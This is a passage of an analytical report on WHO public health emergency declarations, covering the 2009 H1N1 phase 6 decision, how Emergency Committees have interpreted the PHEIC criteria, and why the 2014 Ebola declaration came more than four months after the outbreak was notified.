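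Declaring phase 6 would also affect vaccine production. According to Cheng and Jordans, GlaxoSmithKline had contracts with countries including Britain, Belgium and France that obliged it to supply a pandemic vaccine as soon as possible once a pandemic was declared. Manufacturers would have found it extremely difficult to make seasonal and pandemic vaccines at the same time. Seasonal influenza kills an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, so Johnson feared that switching production too early could lead to more deaths than the new virus would cause.

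This was the best argument for delay, but it had weakened by 11 June, when manufacturers had nearly finished the seasonal vaccine. They already had the virus strain needed for the pandemic vaccine, and a few had started work on it, because the WHO had let preparations begin before phase 6. Marie-Paule Kieny, the WHO's vaccine expert, expected the first doses in September. The late declaration therefore seems to have done little to hold up the pandemic vaccine, and may have protected the seasonal supply. It more clearly damaged the WHO's credibility, as Osterholm argued, because the agency had published a condition and then appeared to be looking for reasons not to apply it.

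### Severity and the decision of 11 June

The Emergency Committee held its third meeting on 5 June. Medical Xpress' *WHO consults emergency flu committee* (2009) reports that the agenda was severity and travel advice, and that the WHO did not expect to decide on phase 6 that day, although the committee was free to recommend it. Members reached a "broad consensus" that future announcements of a phase change should include information on severity, and advised the WHO on what to monitor to assess it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO Convenes International Health Regulations (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2009). Mara (2010), in *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response*, reports that the members did not think they had enough information to go further on the phase.

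Under this advice, the WHO would describe the pandemic's severity in its announcement, but severity would not be a condition for making the announcement. The WHO could therefore answer the governments' complaint without rewriting its criteria.

On 9 June Chan told reporters she personally believed a pandemic was under way, but would announce it once she had "indisputable evidence". The next day she questioned eight countries with large outbreaks. On 11 June the committee reviewed evidence of sustained transmission in at least two WHO regions, including reports from Spain, Britain, Japan and Australia, and unanimously advised moving to phase 6.

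The trigger for phase 6 was the same in June as it had been in May, but the WHO wanted stronger evidence than it had for the earlier phases. In late April it had declared phase 4 on incomplete data, and had settled that the virus had reached phase 5 on a conference call with three advisers. For phase 6 it wanted indisputable proof. John Mackenzie, the Australian virologist who chaired the committee, later told the WHO review that several countries had made an "impassioned plea" at the Assembly for the WHO to wait for good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. He said the committee wanted to be "absolutely certain" because phase 6 had so many ramifications. It is normal to ask for more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences, but the WHO had not said in advance that it would do so, which left governments and the public to assume that it judged every phase in the same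 way.

On 11 June, Chan described the pandemic's severity as "moderate", at least in its early days. Most patients recovered fully, often without medical care, and hospitals in most places were coping. But in some countries about 2% of patients had become severely ill, and between a third and a half of the severe and fatal cases were in previously healthy young and middle-aged people. She also warned that the virus might do more damage in poorer countries. The word "moderate" did not convey all of this well. The WHO had not defined it, and the WHO review found that the agency used such terms both for individual patients' illness and for the pandemic as a whole, which added to the confusion.

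### Did the WHO change its definition of a pandemic?

To critics who thought the WHO had declared a pandemic too readily, a change on its website looked like a loosening of the definition shortly before the declaration. Until 4 May 2009, one page described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed the phrase that day without notice or explanation, and on 5 May it added that pandemics could be mild or severe. It later explained that the old wording referred to a pandemic of H5N1.

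In a 2011 article in the WHO's journal, the researcher Peter Doshi argued that the WHO had not changed its definition of pandemic influenza because it had never formally adopted one. It had published various descriptions, but it declared the pandemic under its separate definition of phase 6. Doshi found it revealing that the WHO had no definition after ten years of planning, and he criticised planners for concentrating on the virus. The epidemiologist Heath Kelly replied that the classical meaning of "pandemic" was clear enough: an epidemic over a very wide area that crosses borders and usually affects many people, regardless of severity.

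Fineberg's committee compared the WHO's guidance from 1999, 2005 and 2009 and found that none of the three documents explicitly required a pandemic to be severe. It concluded that the WHO could reasonably say it had not changed the definition. This is generous to the WHO, because under the 1999 plan it was to declare a pandemic only if serious illness and death were likely in at least one group of people.

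Even so, the charge is inconsistent with the dates. The WHO had left this requirement out of its top phase by 2005, four years before the new virus appeared. It began drafting the 2009 guidance in November 2007 and invited public comments on it in October 2008. The old requirement would probably not have prevented a declaration anyway, given how many of the severely ill were young and previously healthy. In May 2009 the WHO was also considering whether to put severity back into the criteria, which would make little sense if it had just removed it in order to declare a pandemic.

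However, the WHO review found that the agency had "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition" by changing web pages without announcement and then being reluctant to admit its part in the misunderstanding.

Critics also complained that the WHO had exaggerated the danger. Fineberg's committee answered that they should judge the agency by what it knew at the time. Some of the committee's evidence is weak, such as an American scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, which appeared in August, two months after the declaration. A confidential report that Imperial College London prepared for the WHO on 29 April is better evidence. Its best guess, from Mexican data, was that the virus was about as deadly as the 1957 pandemic virus, or slightly deadlier. The 1957 pandemic killed between one and four million people.

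### The secret committee

Some critics alleged that the WHO had rushed to declare phase 6 in order to enrich the vaccine manufacturers whose contracts depended on it. They could not check who had advised Chan, because the WHO kept the names of all the Emergency Committee's members except Mackenzie secret until the emergency ended on 10 August 2010.

Mackenzie defended the secrecy. He had worked with the WHO during SARS and remembered how drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments had pressured experts. Fineberg's committee asked all 15 members and an adviser for their views. Of the nine who replied, five favoured publishing the names and four did not.

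WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists the interests that five members and the adviser had declared, which the WHO released along with the names. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan had consulted for five drug companies, earning less than $10,000 from each, and his research unit had received a grant from the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi Pasteur. Two British members worked in laboratories that did contract research for vaccine companies. Claude Thibeault advised the airlines' trade association, whose members stood to lose from an alarm. The WHO judged that none of these interests was serious enough to exclude anyone. That may be right, but for more than a year outsiders could not judge for themselves.

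Fineberg's committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's decisions. Chan had proposed the review, so it was not wholly independent of the people it examined. But its members saw internal documents and confidential vaccine agreements, and they criticised the WHO on other matters. The chronology also supports their finding, because Japan's figures gave officials grounds to trigger the contracts on 18 May, and they did not do so. The publicly recorded pressure came from governments, which wanted a delay. Of the Emergency Committee members who replied to the review, some thought that phase 6 had come too late, and none thought that it had come too early.

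The WHO review upheld the critics' complaint about secrecy. It accepted that the WHO had meant to protect its advisers, but found that the policy made the agency look as if it had something to hide. It also found that the WHO had no adequate system for handling conflicts of interest. The WHO had taken almost five months to respond publicly to the allegations about the drug industry. The review recommended that the WHO publish the names, backgrounds and relevant interests of proposed committee members for public comment, but keep the committee's discussions confidential.

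## What must be shown before a PHEIC is declared, and has the test been applied consistently?

An outbreak has to pass two tests before it becomes a PHEIC. Officials in the affected country use the four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR to decide whether to notify the WHO. The Director-General then decides whether the event meets the three criteria in the definition of a PHEIC. Researchers who compared the Emergency Committees' published statements found that committees interpreted these criteria inconsistently and often didn't say which ones they thought were met. Committees have explained their reasoning better since 2022, but the criteria are no clearer.

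### From an outbreak to a notification

Each state has a national focal point, an office that the WHO must be able to reach at all hours. It notifies the WHO of even one case of the four listed diseases, such as smallpox. For any other event of possible international concern, officials go through the four questions. As *Global Public Health Security* explains, they must always do this for certain dangerous diseases, including cholera and yellow fever. Since the 2024 amendments, Annex 2 has also named clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause.

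A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to two of the questions. Otherwise, officials hold off on notifying and reassess when they learn more, according to the flowchart in the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*. If they know too little to answer the questions, they should still keep the WHO informed.

An event can easily get two yes answers. The amended Annex 2, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), divides the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any smaller question counts as a yes to the main one. For example, if the international media have asked for more information about the event, officials must answer that there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

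Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, measured how many unnecessary notifications this produces. An investigator answered the four questions for 175 past events involving new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections, using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have notified the WHO of 44 of the 46 events the experts identified, but also of 80 of the other 129. Almost two-thirds of the notifications would therefore have been unnecessary, which the researchers considered acceptable because only two events would have been missed. The experts judged the events by answering much the same four questions, so the study can't show whether these are the right questions.

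Real governments notify less readily than this investigator did. Edelstein and colleagues cited a finding of little evidence that states used Annex 2 routinely. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* drew on responses from 121 focal points in late 2019. Most knew how to notify the WHO, but they had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries. A focal point may also need permission, as in Britain, where it seeks approval from the health department before notifying the WHO of a listed disease, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

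### From a notification to a declaration

Carmen Dolea, who headed the WHO's IHR secretariat, set out the next steps in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (2023). WHO staff verify the report and carry out a rapid risk assessment, during which they consider whether to convene an Emergency Committee. If the Director-General thinks a PHEIC is occurring, Article 12 of the IHR requires them to consult the affected state. The Director-General then asks the committee which temporary recommendations to issue and, if the Director-General and the state can't agree within 48 hours, whether there is a PHEIC.

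The government has no veto. It can present its views to the committee, but it can't have the meeting postponed to do so, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The wording also seems to allow a declaration before any committee has met, as in May 2026, provided the affected states agree. This is not entirely clear, because Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider.

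The Director-General chooses the committee's members, mostly from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one person nominated by an affected state. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must tell all states who the members are and what they advised. This would have prevented the WHO from keeping the members' names secret, as it did in 2009.

Most deadlines in this process apply to governments. The IHR set no deadline for the Director-General to convene a committee or reach a decision. In April 2009 the first committee met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The committee on MERS first met about ten months after the WHO received the first notification.

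To be a PHEIC, an event must meet three criteria: it must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The IHR do not define "extraordinary". The second criterion can be met before a disease crosses a border, because a risk that it will is enough. The third requires only that a coordinated response might be needed. Even Dolea's slides leave out "potentially" and state that a PHEIC "requires" a coordinated response.

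Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the information from the affected state, Annex 2, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. A Director-General who determines that an event is a PHEIC must also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. Article 12 does not rank these considerations, or specify how strong the evidence must be or whether the risk of travel bans should count for or against a declaration. Annex 2 lists that risk as a reason to notify the WHO, but some committees have treated it as a reason not to declare a PHEIC.

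### A cluster that must be notified but need not be declared

Suppose eleven guests at a seaside hotel develop severe pneumonia within a week, and three of them die. The first laboratory tests do not find a cause. Two of the sick guests have already flown home to another country.

| Question in Annex 2 | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes | Eleven cases and three deaths are a lot for one hotel in one week |
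| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Nobody knows the cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes | Two patients have travelled abroad, and they may be infectious |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Yes | The hotel is in an area popular with foreign tourists |

The government must notify the WHO. Five days later a laboratory finds *Legionella* in the patients and in the hotel's cooling system, which engineers then shut down. These bacteria grow in water, and people catch them by breathing in contaminated droplets, but hardly ever from one another.

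The Director-General now has little reason to declare a PHEIC. Outbreaks like this are familiar, so it would be hard to call this one extraordinary. Other guests may fall ill after going home, but they will not start outbreaks there. Health ministries need to find them, which they can do with a few phone calls. The government was still right to notify the WHO, because at the time the facts were just as consistent with a new virus.

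If the laboratory had instead found a new coronavirus, and a nurse who treated the guests had caught it, the answers to the four questions would be the same, but committees could disagree about whether the event met the three criteria. One committee might decide that any new virus that spreads between people is extraordinary, and that a single infected nurse is enough of a risk to other states. Another might wait to see whether the nurse infected anyone else, and the IHR has no rule for deciding which of them is right.

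### MERS, Zika and yellow fever

Two studies of Emergency Committee statements concluded that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read the statements from all 66 meetings held between 2009 and early 2020, which concerned nine events. For each meeting, they recorded which of the three criteria the committee had stated or implied, and which other factors it had mentioned, such as gaps in knowledge. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) covers 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher coded these statements without categories fixed in advance, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes.

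The committee on MERS met ten times between July 2013 and September 2015 and never advised declaring a PHEIC. In 2015 South Korea had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths, the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. At its last meeting, the committee warned that "the global community will remain at significant risk for further outbreaks" and called for international collaboration. This came close to saying that MERS met two of the three criteria. But the committee never called MERS extraordinary, the third criterion, although the virus was new. It justified its position by citing the lack of sustained spread between people and the fact that most outbreaks were in hospitals.

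The Zika committee, by contrast, advised a PHEIC at its first meeting, on 1 February 2016. The virus had reached 25 countries in the Americas, and the committee was concerned about a possible link with neurological disorders, including microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. According to Mullen and colleagues, the committee did not mention a risk of international spread, a need for a coordinated response or an extraordinary event in its statement. It did not indicate that it had considered the unexplained link extraordinary until its last meeting, in November.

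The two committees also responded differently to uncertainty. The Zika committee treated how little scientists knew as a reason to declare an emergency, while the MERS committee, at its first meeting, treated it as a reason to ask for more information and meet again eight days later. Either approach can be sensible, and declaring early may be better if the unknown harm could be severe and permanent, as with birth defects. But neither committee explained why its approach suited its disease.

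In 2016 another committee met twice about a yellow fever outbreak in Angola. It said the outbreak posed a risk to other states through international spread and that more international support was needed, but it did not advise a PHEIC. The best defence of this decision is that an old disease with an effective vaccine isn't extraordinary. But polio was also an old disease with a vaccine when the WHO declared it a PHEIC two years earlier. The polio committee argued that the spread was extraordinary because the world was so close to eradicating the disease. That is a fair distinction, but it shows that "extraordinary" can be interpreted very broadly.

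### Differences over each criterion

Committees differed just as much in how they interpreted the other two criteria. Some seemed to want evidence that a disease had already crossed borders, while others accepted a risk that it would. The polio committee cited the coming Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to keep the polio emergency in force, because pilgrims could carry the virus home. The MERS committee did not cite the Hajj as adding to the risk of international spread, even though MERS was centred on Saudi Arabia.

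For H1N1, polio and the West African Ebola outbreak, it was enough that the event needed international coordination, even if coordination was already under way. But in May 2018 the committee on a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC advised against a PHEIC partly because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". On that interpretation, a quick response by the WHO makes a declaration less likely. In June 2019 the committee on the next Ebola outbreak there called it extraordinary and accepted that it had spread to Uganda, but still found that it did not meet all three criteria.

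The two teams of researchers sometimes disagreed about what a committee had said. Mullen and colleagues reported that the H1N1 committee had found all three criteria met in April 2009, including that the event was extraordinary. The 2025 study reports that the committee did not explicitly call H1N1 extraordinary when it advised the PHEIC, and used the word only when advising that the emergency should end. The committee's first statement was only 217 words long and left much open to interpretation. The difference may arise because Mullen and colleagues also counted criteria that a committee had only implied.

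Both teams left out the press conferences that followed most meetings, at which the Director-General and the committee's chair often gave further reasons. Mullen and colleagues argued that this was fair because what came out at a press conference depended on journalists' questions, and the written statement ought to be complete. That is a good reason to criticise the statements, but because they left out the press conferences, the studies are stronger evidence of inconsistent explanations than of inconsistent decisions. A committee can make the right decision and explain it badly, and neither study could show that MERS should have been a PHEIC or that Zika should not have been.

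### What changed after COVID-19

Statements averaged 1,020 words before the pandemic and have averaged 2,992 since, according to the 2025 study. The longer statements also contained more of the information outsiders needed. Committees began to record regularly whether members had conflicts of interest, and in the later part of the pandemic they added a section on their deliberations. In 2022 the mpox committee became the first to discuss all three criteria in detail. Its statement set out the members' disagreement, and Tedros then overruled the majority.

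The review committee that examined the IHR's performance during COVID-19 recommended a standard template for Emergency Committee statements, including the reasons and evidence for the committee's advice. It also said that Emergency Committee members should not have to reach a consensus. Dolea reported in 2023 that the statements now followed a single template, and that the Emergency Committee's reports to the Director-General included dissenting views without naming those who held them.

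The improvement was uneven. The COVID-19 committee did not refer to all three criteria in one statement until May 2023, when it advised ending the emergency. At its previous meeting, it had wanted to keep the PHEIC partly to "maintain global attention to COVID-19", which is not one of the criteria. The mpox committee also advised ending its emergency in May 2023, because cases had fallen and countries could manage the disease in the long term, but it did not revisit the criteria it had discussed carefully the year before. Outsiders still do not know exactly how a committee reaches its conclusion, for example whether a simple majority is enough.

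Some members of the mpox committee complained that the criteria themselves were inadequate, but the 2024 amendments did not change any of the three. Under Article 12, however, a PHEIC now ends when the event no longer meets the definition, so a committee that wants to end one has to apply the criteria again. The World Health Assembly also asked the Director-General to develop, in consultation with member states, an approach to assessing risk to inform future decisions. Depending on how specific it is, this approach could meet much of the researchers' request.

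### Why committees have differed

Vague wording is part of the explanation. Edelstein and colleagues compared their investigator's answers to each question in Annex 2 with the experts' later judgements. The answers matched for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but for only 58% on whether the event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. The committees were answering different questions, but judging whether an event is "extraordinary" is much like judging whether it is "unusual" or "serious", so it isn't surprising that committees disagree about it too.

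But vagueness can't explain why committees differed on points that the text settles. The definition refers to a risk of spread, so no committee should require proof that a disease has already crossed a border. Mullen and colleagues blamed such mistakes partly on the committees' lack of experts in global health law. A lawyer might well have caught this one, but no committee in their study included such an expert, so they couldn't compare committees with and without one. The later improvement in the statements also suggests that a good template can partly substitute for a lawyer.

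Committees may instead have been asking whether a declaration would do any good. This would explain why the 2018 committee cared about the quality of the existing response, and why the COVID-19 committee cared about global attention. It would also fit committees' worries that a PHEIC would lead governments to close borders. Mullen and colleagues objected that the IHR give committees no authority to consider political and social effects, and argued that committees should judge only whether the event meets the criteria.

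They were right about the committees, but Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic, and one of the stated purposes of the IHR is to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. It would make sense for the committee to say whether the event meets the definition, and for the Director-General to take responsibility openly for weighing anything else. When a committee mixes the two, outsiders can't tell whether it thought the outbreak wasn't an emergency or that declaring one would be unwise.

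Clear wording, lawyers and a strict division of labour would not remove all of the inconsistency. MERS killed a large share of its known patients but rarely spread outside hospitals, while Zika was usually mild in adults but seemed to harm unborn children. There is no obvious way to compare the two on one scale, so a committee that treated them differently was not necessarily being arbitrary.

### Clearer rules or better reasons?

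Both teams wanted the WHO to publish a standard interpretation of the three criteria. There is a precedent in the WHO's guidance on Annex 2 for national officials, which uses case scenarios to show how to answer the questions. Mullen and colleagues also recommended training committee members in the IHR, appointing legal experts, and requiring every statement to give the evidence for and against each criterion. They wanted the WHO to deal with harmful travel bans separately from the decision to declare.

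Almost 200 governments will not easily agree on a standard interpretation, since even two teams that both want consistency interpret the same phrase in opposite ways. The 2025 study suggests that a disease might meet the second criterion if it has spread across countries or continents. Mullen and colleagues thought that waiting for such spread would go against the spirit of rules meant to prevent it. Their interpretation is better because it follows the wording and lets the WHO act while a disease is still in one country.

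The 2025 study also proposes using "unusual or unexpected" as the test for an ordinary PHEIC and reserving "extraordinary" for a pandemic emergency, which would require another amendment to the IHR. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* had earlier proposed making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for a PHEIC. That proposal came out of the West African Ebola epidemic and would have suited it well, because weak health systems were quickly overwhelmed. It would have suited H1N1 less well, because some of the first confirmed cases were in the United States, which needed little outside help to investigate them. Criteria based on one emergency may not fit the next, which is also an argument against the same proposal's recommendation to review the criteria after every major emergency.

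This is the main argument for leaving the Director-General some discretion. Edelstein and colleagues quoted the view that the flexibility of Annex 2 makes the IHR "future-proof", and the same applies to the definition of a PHEIC. The people who wrote it in 2005 did not have to foresee a mosquito-borne virus that might cause birth defects. A precise rule also does not guarantee consistency, as the WHO's handling of phase 6 in 2009 showed.

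A committee with discretion should still give its reasons. Judges decide hard cases without a formula, but they have to explain their decisions and say why earlier cases were different. In a page or two, a committee could state its view on each criterion, give the evidence, and explain, for example, why yellow fever is unlike polio. Committee members would still disagree, as they did over mpox, but governments and researchers would know what the disagreement was about. This would not require amending the IHR, and the July 2022 statement shows that it is feasible.

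Better statements can help only once a committee has met. Neither study could cover outbreaks for which no Director-General convened a committee, or the months before a first meeting, when most of the delay can occur. The committee on the West African Ebola outbreak advised a PHEIC at its first meeting, but that meeting came more than four months after the first notification. The review after COVID-19 recommended that the WHO publish its process for deciding when to convene a committee, and Dolea reported that staff now consider the question systematically in their risk assessments. A deadline for convening a committee would do more to reduce delay, and the IHR already impose deadlines on governments.

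## Why did the 2014 Ebola declaration come more than four months after the outbreak was notified?

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, 138 days later. For about half that time, many experts expected the outbreak to die out, as earlier ones had. By early June it was the largest Ebola outbreak on record, and WHO staff in Africa were proposing a declaration. Senior officials in Geneva resisted, partly because they feared how the affected governments would react.

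### March to August 2014

In the table, the March count comes from WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) and the late April count from Infection Control Today's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (2014). The last two counts for June come from Common Dreams (2014) and from *Ebola in West Africa* by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders). The August count comes from WHO (2014).

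| Date in 2014 | Event | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | The WHO announces the outbreak in Guinea | 49 | 29 |
| 10 April | Liberia has five confirmed cases and 20 suspected ones | 25 in Liberia | 12 in Liberia |
| 23 April | The outbreak continues in Guinea | 218 in Guinea | 141 in Guinea |
| Early June | WHO staff in Africa propose declaring an emergency | About 425 | – |
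| About 20 June | MSF warns that the epidemic is out of control in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone | 528 | 337 |
| Late June | The WHO's Africa director calls for an urgent increase in the response | At least 600 | 390 |
| Late July | A sick traveller carries the virus from Liberia to Nigeria by air | – | – |
| 6–7 August | The Emergency Committee meets for the first time and unanimously advises a PHEIC | 1,711 (by 4 August) | 932 (by 4 August) |
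| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | – | – |

The outbreak arguably met the definition of a PHEIC long before August. Ebola had never broken out in this part of Africa before. According to WHO's *Ebola virus disease in Guinea* (2014), on the day of the first notice officials were investigating suspected cases in Conakry, Guinea's capital, and near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* therefore says the outbreak met the legal criteria in March. April is a safer date, because by April 10 laboratories had confirmed the five Liberian cases that Infection Control Today reported.

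In early April, WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters that the outbreak was no different from previous ones. Some WHO staff were much more worried, according to *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News. In mid-April, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in the WHO's Africa office, asked Geneva for half a dozen experienced responders in an email headed "WE NEED SUPPORT". Pierre Formenty, the Ebola specialist whom the WHO sent to Guinea, reported that patients with no known link to other cases were appearing all over Conakry, so part of the epidemic was hidden.

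The WHO also graded emergencies on an internal scale. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, recounts that on 24 March officials recommended grade 2, meaning "moderate public health consequences". That grade allowed the WHO to send more experts without alarming Guinea's trading partners. Chan did not raise the outbreak to grade 3 until late July.

### The emails of June 2014

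The Associated Press published its investigation in March 2015, after obtaining internal emails and memos. On 4 June 2014 Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand opposed this because she thought a declaration would not help control the epidemic, and the recommendations that had to accompany it might hurt the affected countries. She saw a declaration as a "last resort" and preferred diplomacy for the time being.

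On 10 June Briand, Keiji Fukuda and others told Chan in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. But they argued that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". According to Honigsbaum, they also warned that it might make the affected countries less willing to work with the WHO, and wanted to treat the outbreak as a "sub-regional" problem.

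Fukuda had reasoned similarly about phase 6 in 2009. But whether an event is a PHEIC depends on the risk to other states, not on whether declaring one would be useful, and according to the memo, the virus was expected to reach three more states.

The officials also worried about trade and religion. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Its health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths with the WHO, and Formenty believed that it left out suspected and probable cases to reassure foreigners working in the mines. The pilgrimage to Mecca was due in October, and any Saudi restrictions on Guinean pilgrims would have caused trouble for the government of a mostly Muslim country. When the WHO published figures that differed from Guinea's, Guinean officials saw this as a threat to their credibility. A government spokesman later denied that they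 had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

The WHO denied that politics had delayed the declaration. Its spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News. Her denial is hard to believe, because one memo advised against even holding a meeting on the grounds that governments might take offence.

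The WHO also replied that people confuse a declaration with the work of fighting an outbreak, and that it had mounted a strong response from the start. In internal talking points, it argued that because people constantly crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, it had to see whether countries without such traffic were at risk. It considered that they were not at risk until the traveller reached Nigeria in July. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, found it "very strange" to argue that an epidemic in three countries was not international. The PHEIC definition supports his objection, since it refers to "other States" and makes no exception for neighbours.

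### Politics, money and a mistaken expectation

Politics explains only part of the delay. Most experts in early 2014 thought of Ebola as a disease of remote forests in central Africa, where outbreaks tended to die out. Every earlier Ebola outbreak had ended without a PHEIC. In May, David Heymann of Chatham House, a London think tank, said that with good hygiene and nursing precautions the virus was "too virulent to sustain its transmission". Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came home from Conakry that month believing that cases had peaked. Neither man worked for the WHO, so their optimism suggests that its officials could have made the same mistake in good faith.

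This expectation can account for April and May, but not for June and July, when the outbreak had already outgrown all previous ones.

The WHO was also short of money and staff. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20% in 2013, and in the spring of 2014 it was also dealing with polio and MERS. At a meeting on 2 June, one of the WHO's scientists, Stéphane Hugonnet, described the agency as "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The strain probably made it harder to send good people to Guinea, and may have distracted senior officials. But it is a poor explanation for why a committee wasn't convened sooner, because the one that finally met did its work in ten hours of teleconferences.

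Critics have also blamed the WHO's Africa office, but its weakness explains the poor response on the ground better than it explains the late declaration. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO staff member who sat on the Ebola committee, said that competent people in Africa never reached positions where they could act, and that the WHO tended to reward those who deferred to local authorities. MSF's mission chief in Guinea, Marc Poncin, thought many of the managers the WHO sent to Conakry had no idea how to run an Ebola response. But staff in Africa asked for help in April and proposed a declaration in June, and officials in Geneva turned the proposal down.

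The main cause of the last nine weeks of delay was therefore the judgement of senior officials. This was partly a political wish to avoid angering a government, but Briand also predicted that a declaration would do more harm than good. She was partly right, since more than 40 countries later restricted travel or trade beyond what the WHO advised. She told the Associated Press that for a developing country a declaration was like a "death warrant". Michael Osterholm compared this attitude to not calling the fire brigade for fear that the engines would disturb the neighbourhood. His comparison is fair only if a declaration would have brought help, which was uncertain in 2014.

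### The polio declaration of May 2014

Three months before the Ebola declaration, on 5 May, Chan declared the international spread of polio a PHEIC. The polio committee had unanimously advised this at its first meeting, on 28 and 29 April, according to WHO (2014). The WHO's polio chief, Bruce Aylward, told reporters that there had been 74 wild polio cases so far that year, 59 of them in Pakistan (WHO, *Polio Presser*, 2014). Guinea alone had by then reported about three times as many Ebola cases.

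Both committees reached a unanimous view at their first meeting. The difference was in how readily the WHO convened them.

The number of cases mattered less for polio because the aim was to eradicate it. Spread between countries had almost stopped from January 2012 until the low transmission season of early 2013. In the low season of 2014, the virus spread abroad from three countries, and the high season was about to begin.

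It was also politically easier to declare an emergency for polio. Governments had been working to eradicate it since 1988, and the World Health Assembly had already called the task an emergency in 2012, according to *World Polio Day* (2014). The declaration put pressure on them to finish a job they had agreed to. According to *Achieving the end game*, the declaration's main purpose was to "catalyze political advocacy". Aylward reported "a lot of goodwill" among the affected countries the WHO had consulted.

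The WHO also had a useful measure to recommend against polio. It asked the three countries exporting the virus to vaccinate residents before they travelled abroad and give them a certificate. Helen Rees, who chaired the committee, said it had looked for measures that would affect travel and trade as little as possible. Ebola had no licensed vaccine in 2014, so Briand could reasonably doubt that recommendations would do as much good. The WHO also had better information about polio. Laboratories could trace a poliovirus to its origin within days by reading its genes, whereas in Guinea the WHO was struggling to get a full count of Ebola patients.

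The polio decision undermines the WHO's argument about porous borders, because spread between neighbours counted towards that decision in May and so should have counted for Ebola in June. All three polio exports in early 2014 were between neighbours: from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq, and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. Pakistan's virus had reached Israel and Egypt in earlier years, but the committee based its advice largely on the new spread in the low season.

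The WHO did not act quickly on polio either. International spread caused about 60% of the 417 cases in 2013, but no committee met that year. Even with willing governments, a vaccine and good data, the WHO waited until the spread threatened a programme it had run for 25 years.

### What the two panels of 2015 concluded

The WHO's Executive Board asked for an outside assessment in January 2015, and Chan appointed the panel in March. In a cautious first report that May, the panel found it "still unclear" why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015).

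By July, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) was blunter, calling the delays in declaring a PHEIC "significant and unjustifiable". It found that "independent and courageous decision-making" had been absent in the early months. It described the WHO as used to giving technical advice and uncomfortable challenging its member states, and said the agency seemed to have hoped that good diplomacy could manage the crisis.

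The panel listed both political and non-political causes, including concern about challenging governments, fear of economic damage, unreliable reports, confusion over what counted as a case, and earlier criticism of the WHO for declaring H1N1 an emergency. It did not rank them. The panel also blamed other countries for ignoring warnings, and noted that the WHO had no intermediate alert before a full PHEIC.

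The emails show that by 10 June, at least, Chan's senior advisers knew the virus might reach three more countries and had told her so, but still thought a declaration unwise. The panel, by contrast, thought that early warnings either had not reached the WHO's leaders or had not struck them as significant.

The second panel, set up by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had 19 members and was independent of the WHO. It published its findings in November 2015. Ashish Jha, a panel member, called the delay in sounding the alarm the WHO's "most egregious failure", according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015). *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) made proposals that address the motives recorded in the emails. It recommended giving the power to declare an emergency to a standing committee protected from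 political pressure. It also recommended that the WHO praise governments that reported outbreaks quickly and name those that did not, and that funders compensate countries for the economic losses that reporting might cause.

Heymann, a member of this panel, had expected in May 2014 that good hygiene would stop the virus. His expectation shows how much easier the early signs were to read afterwards, but it does not weaken the panel's criticism of the WHO's conduct in June and July.

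### Would an earlier declaration have saved lives?

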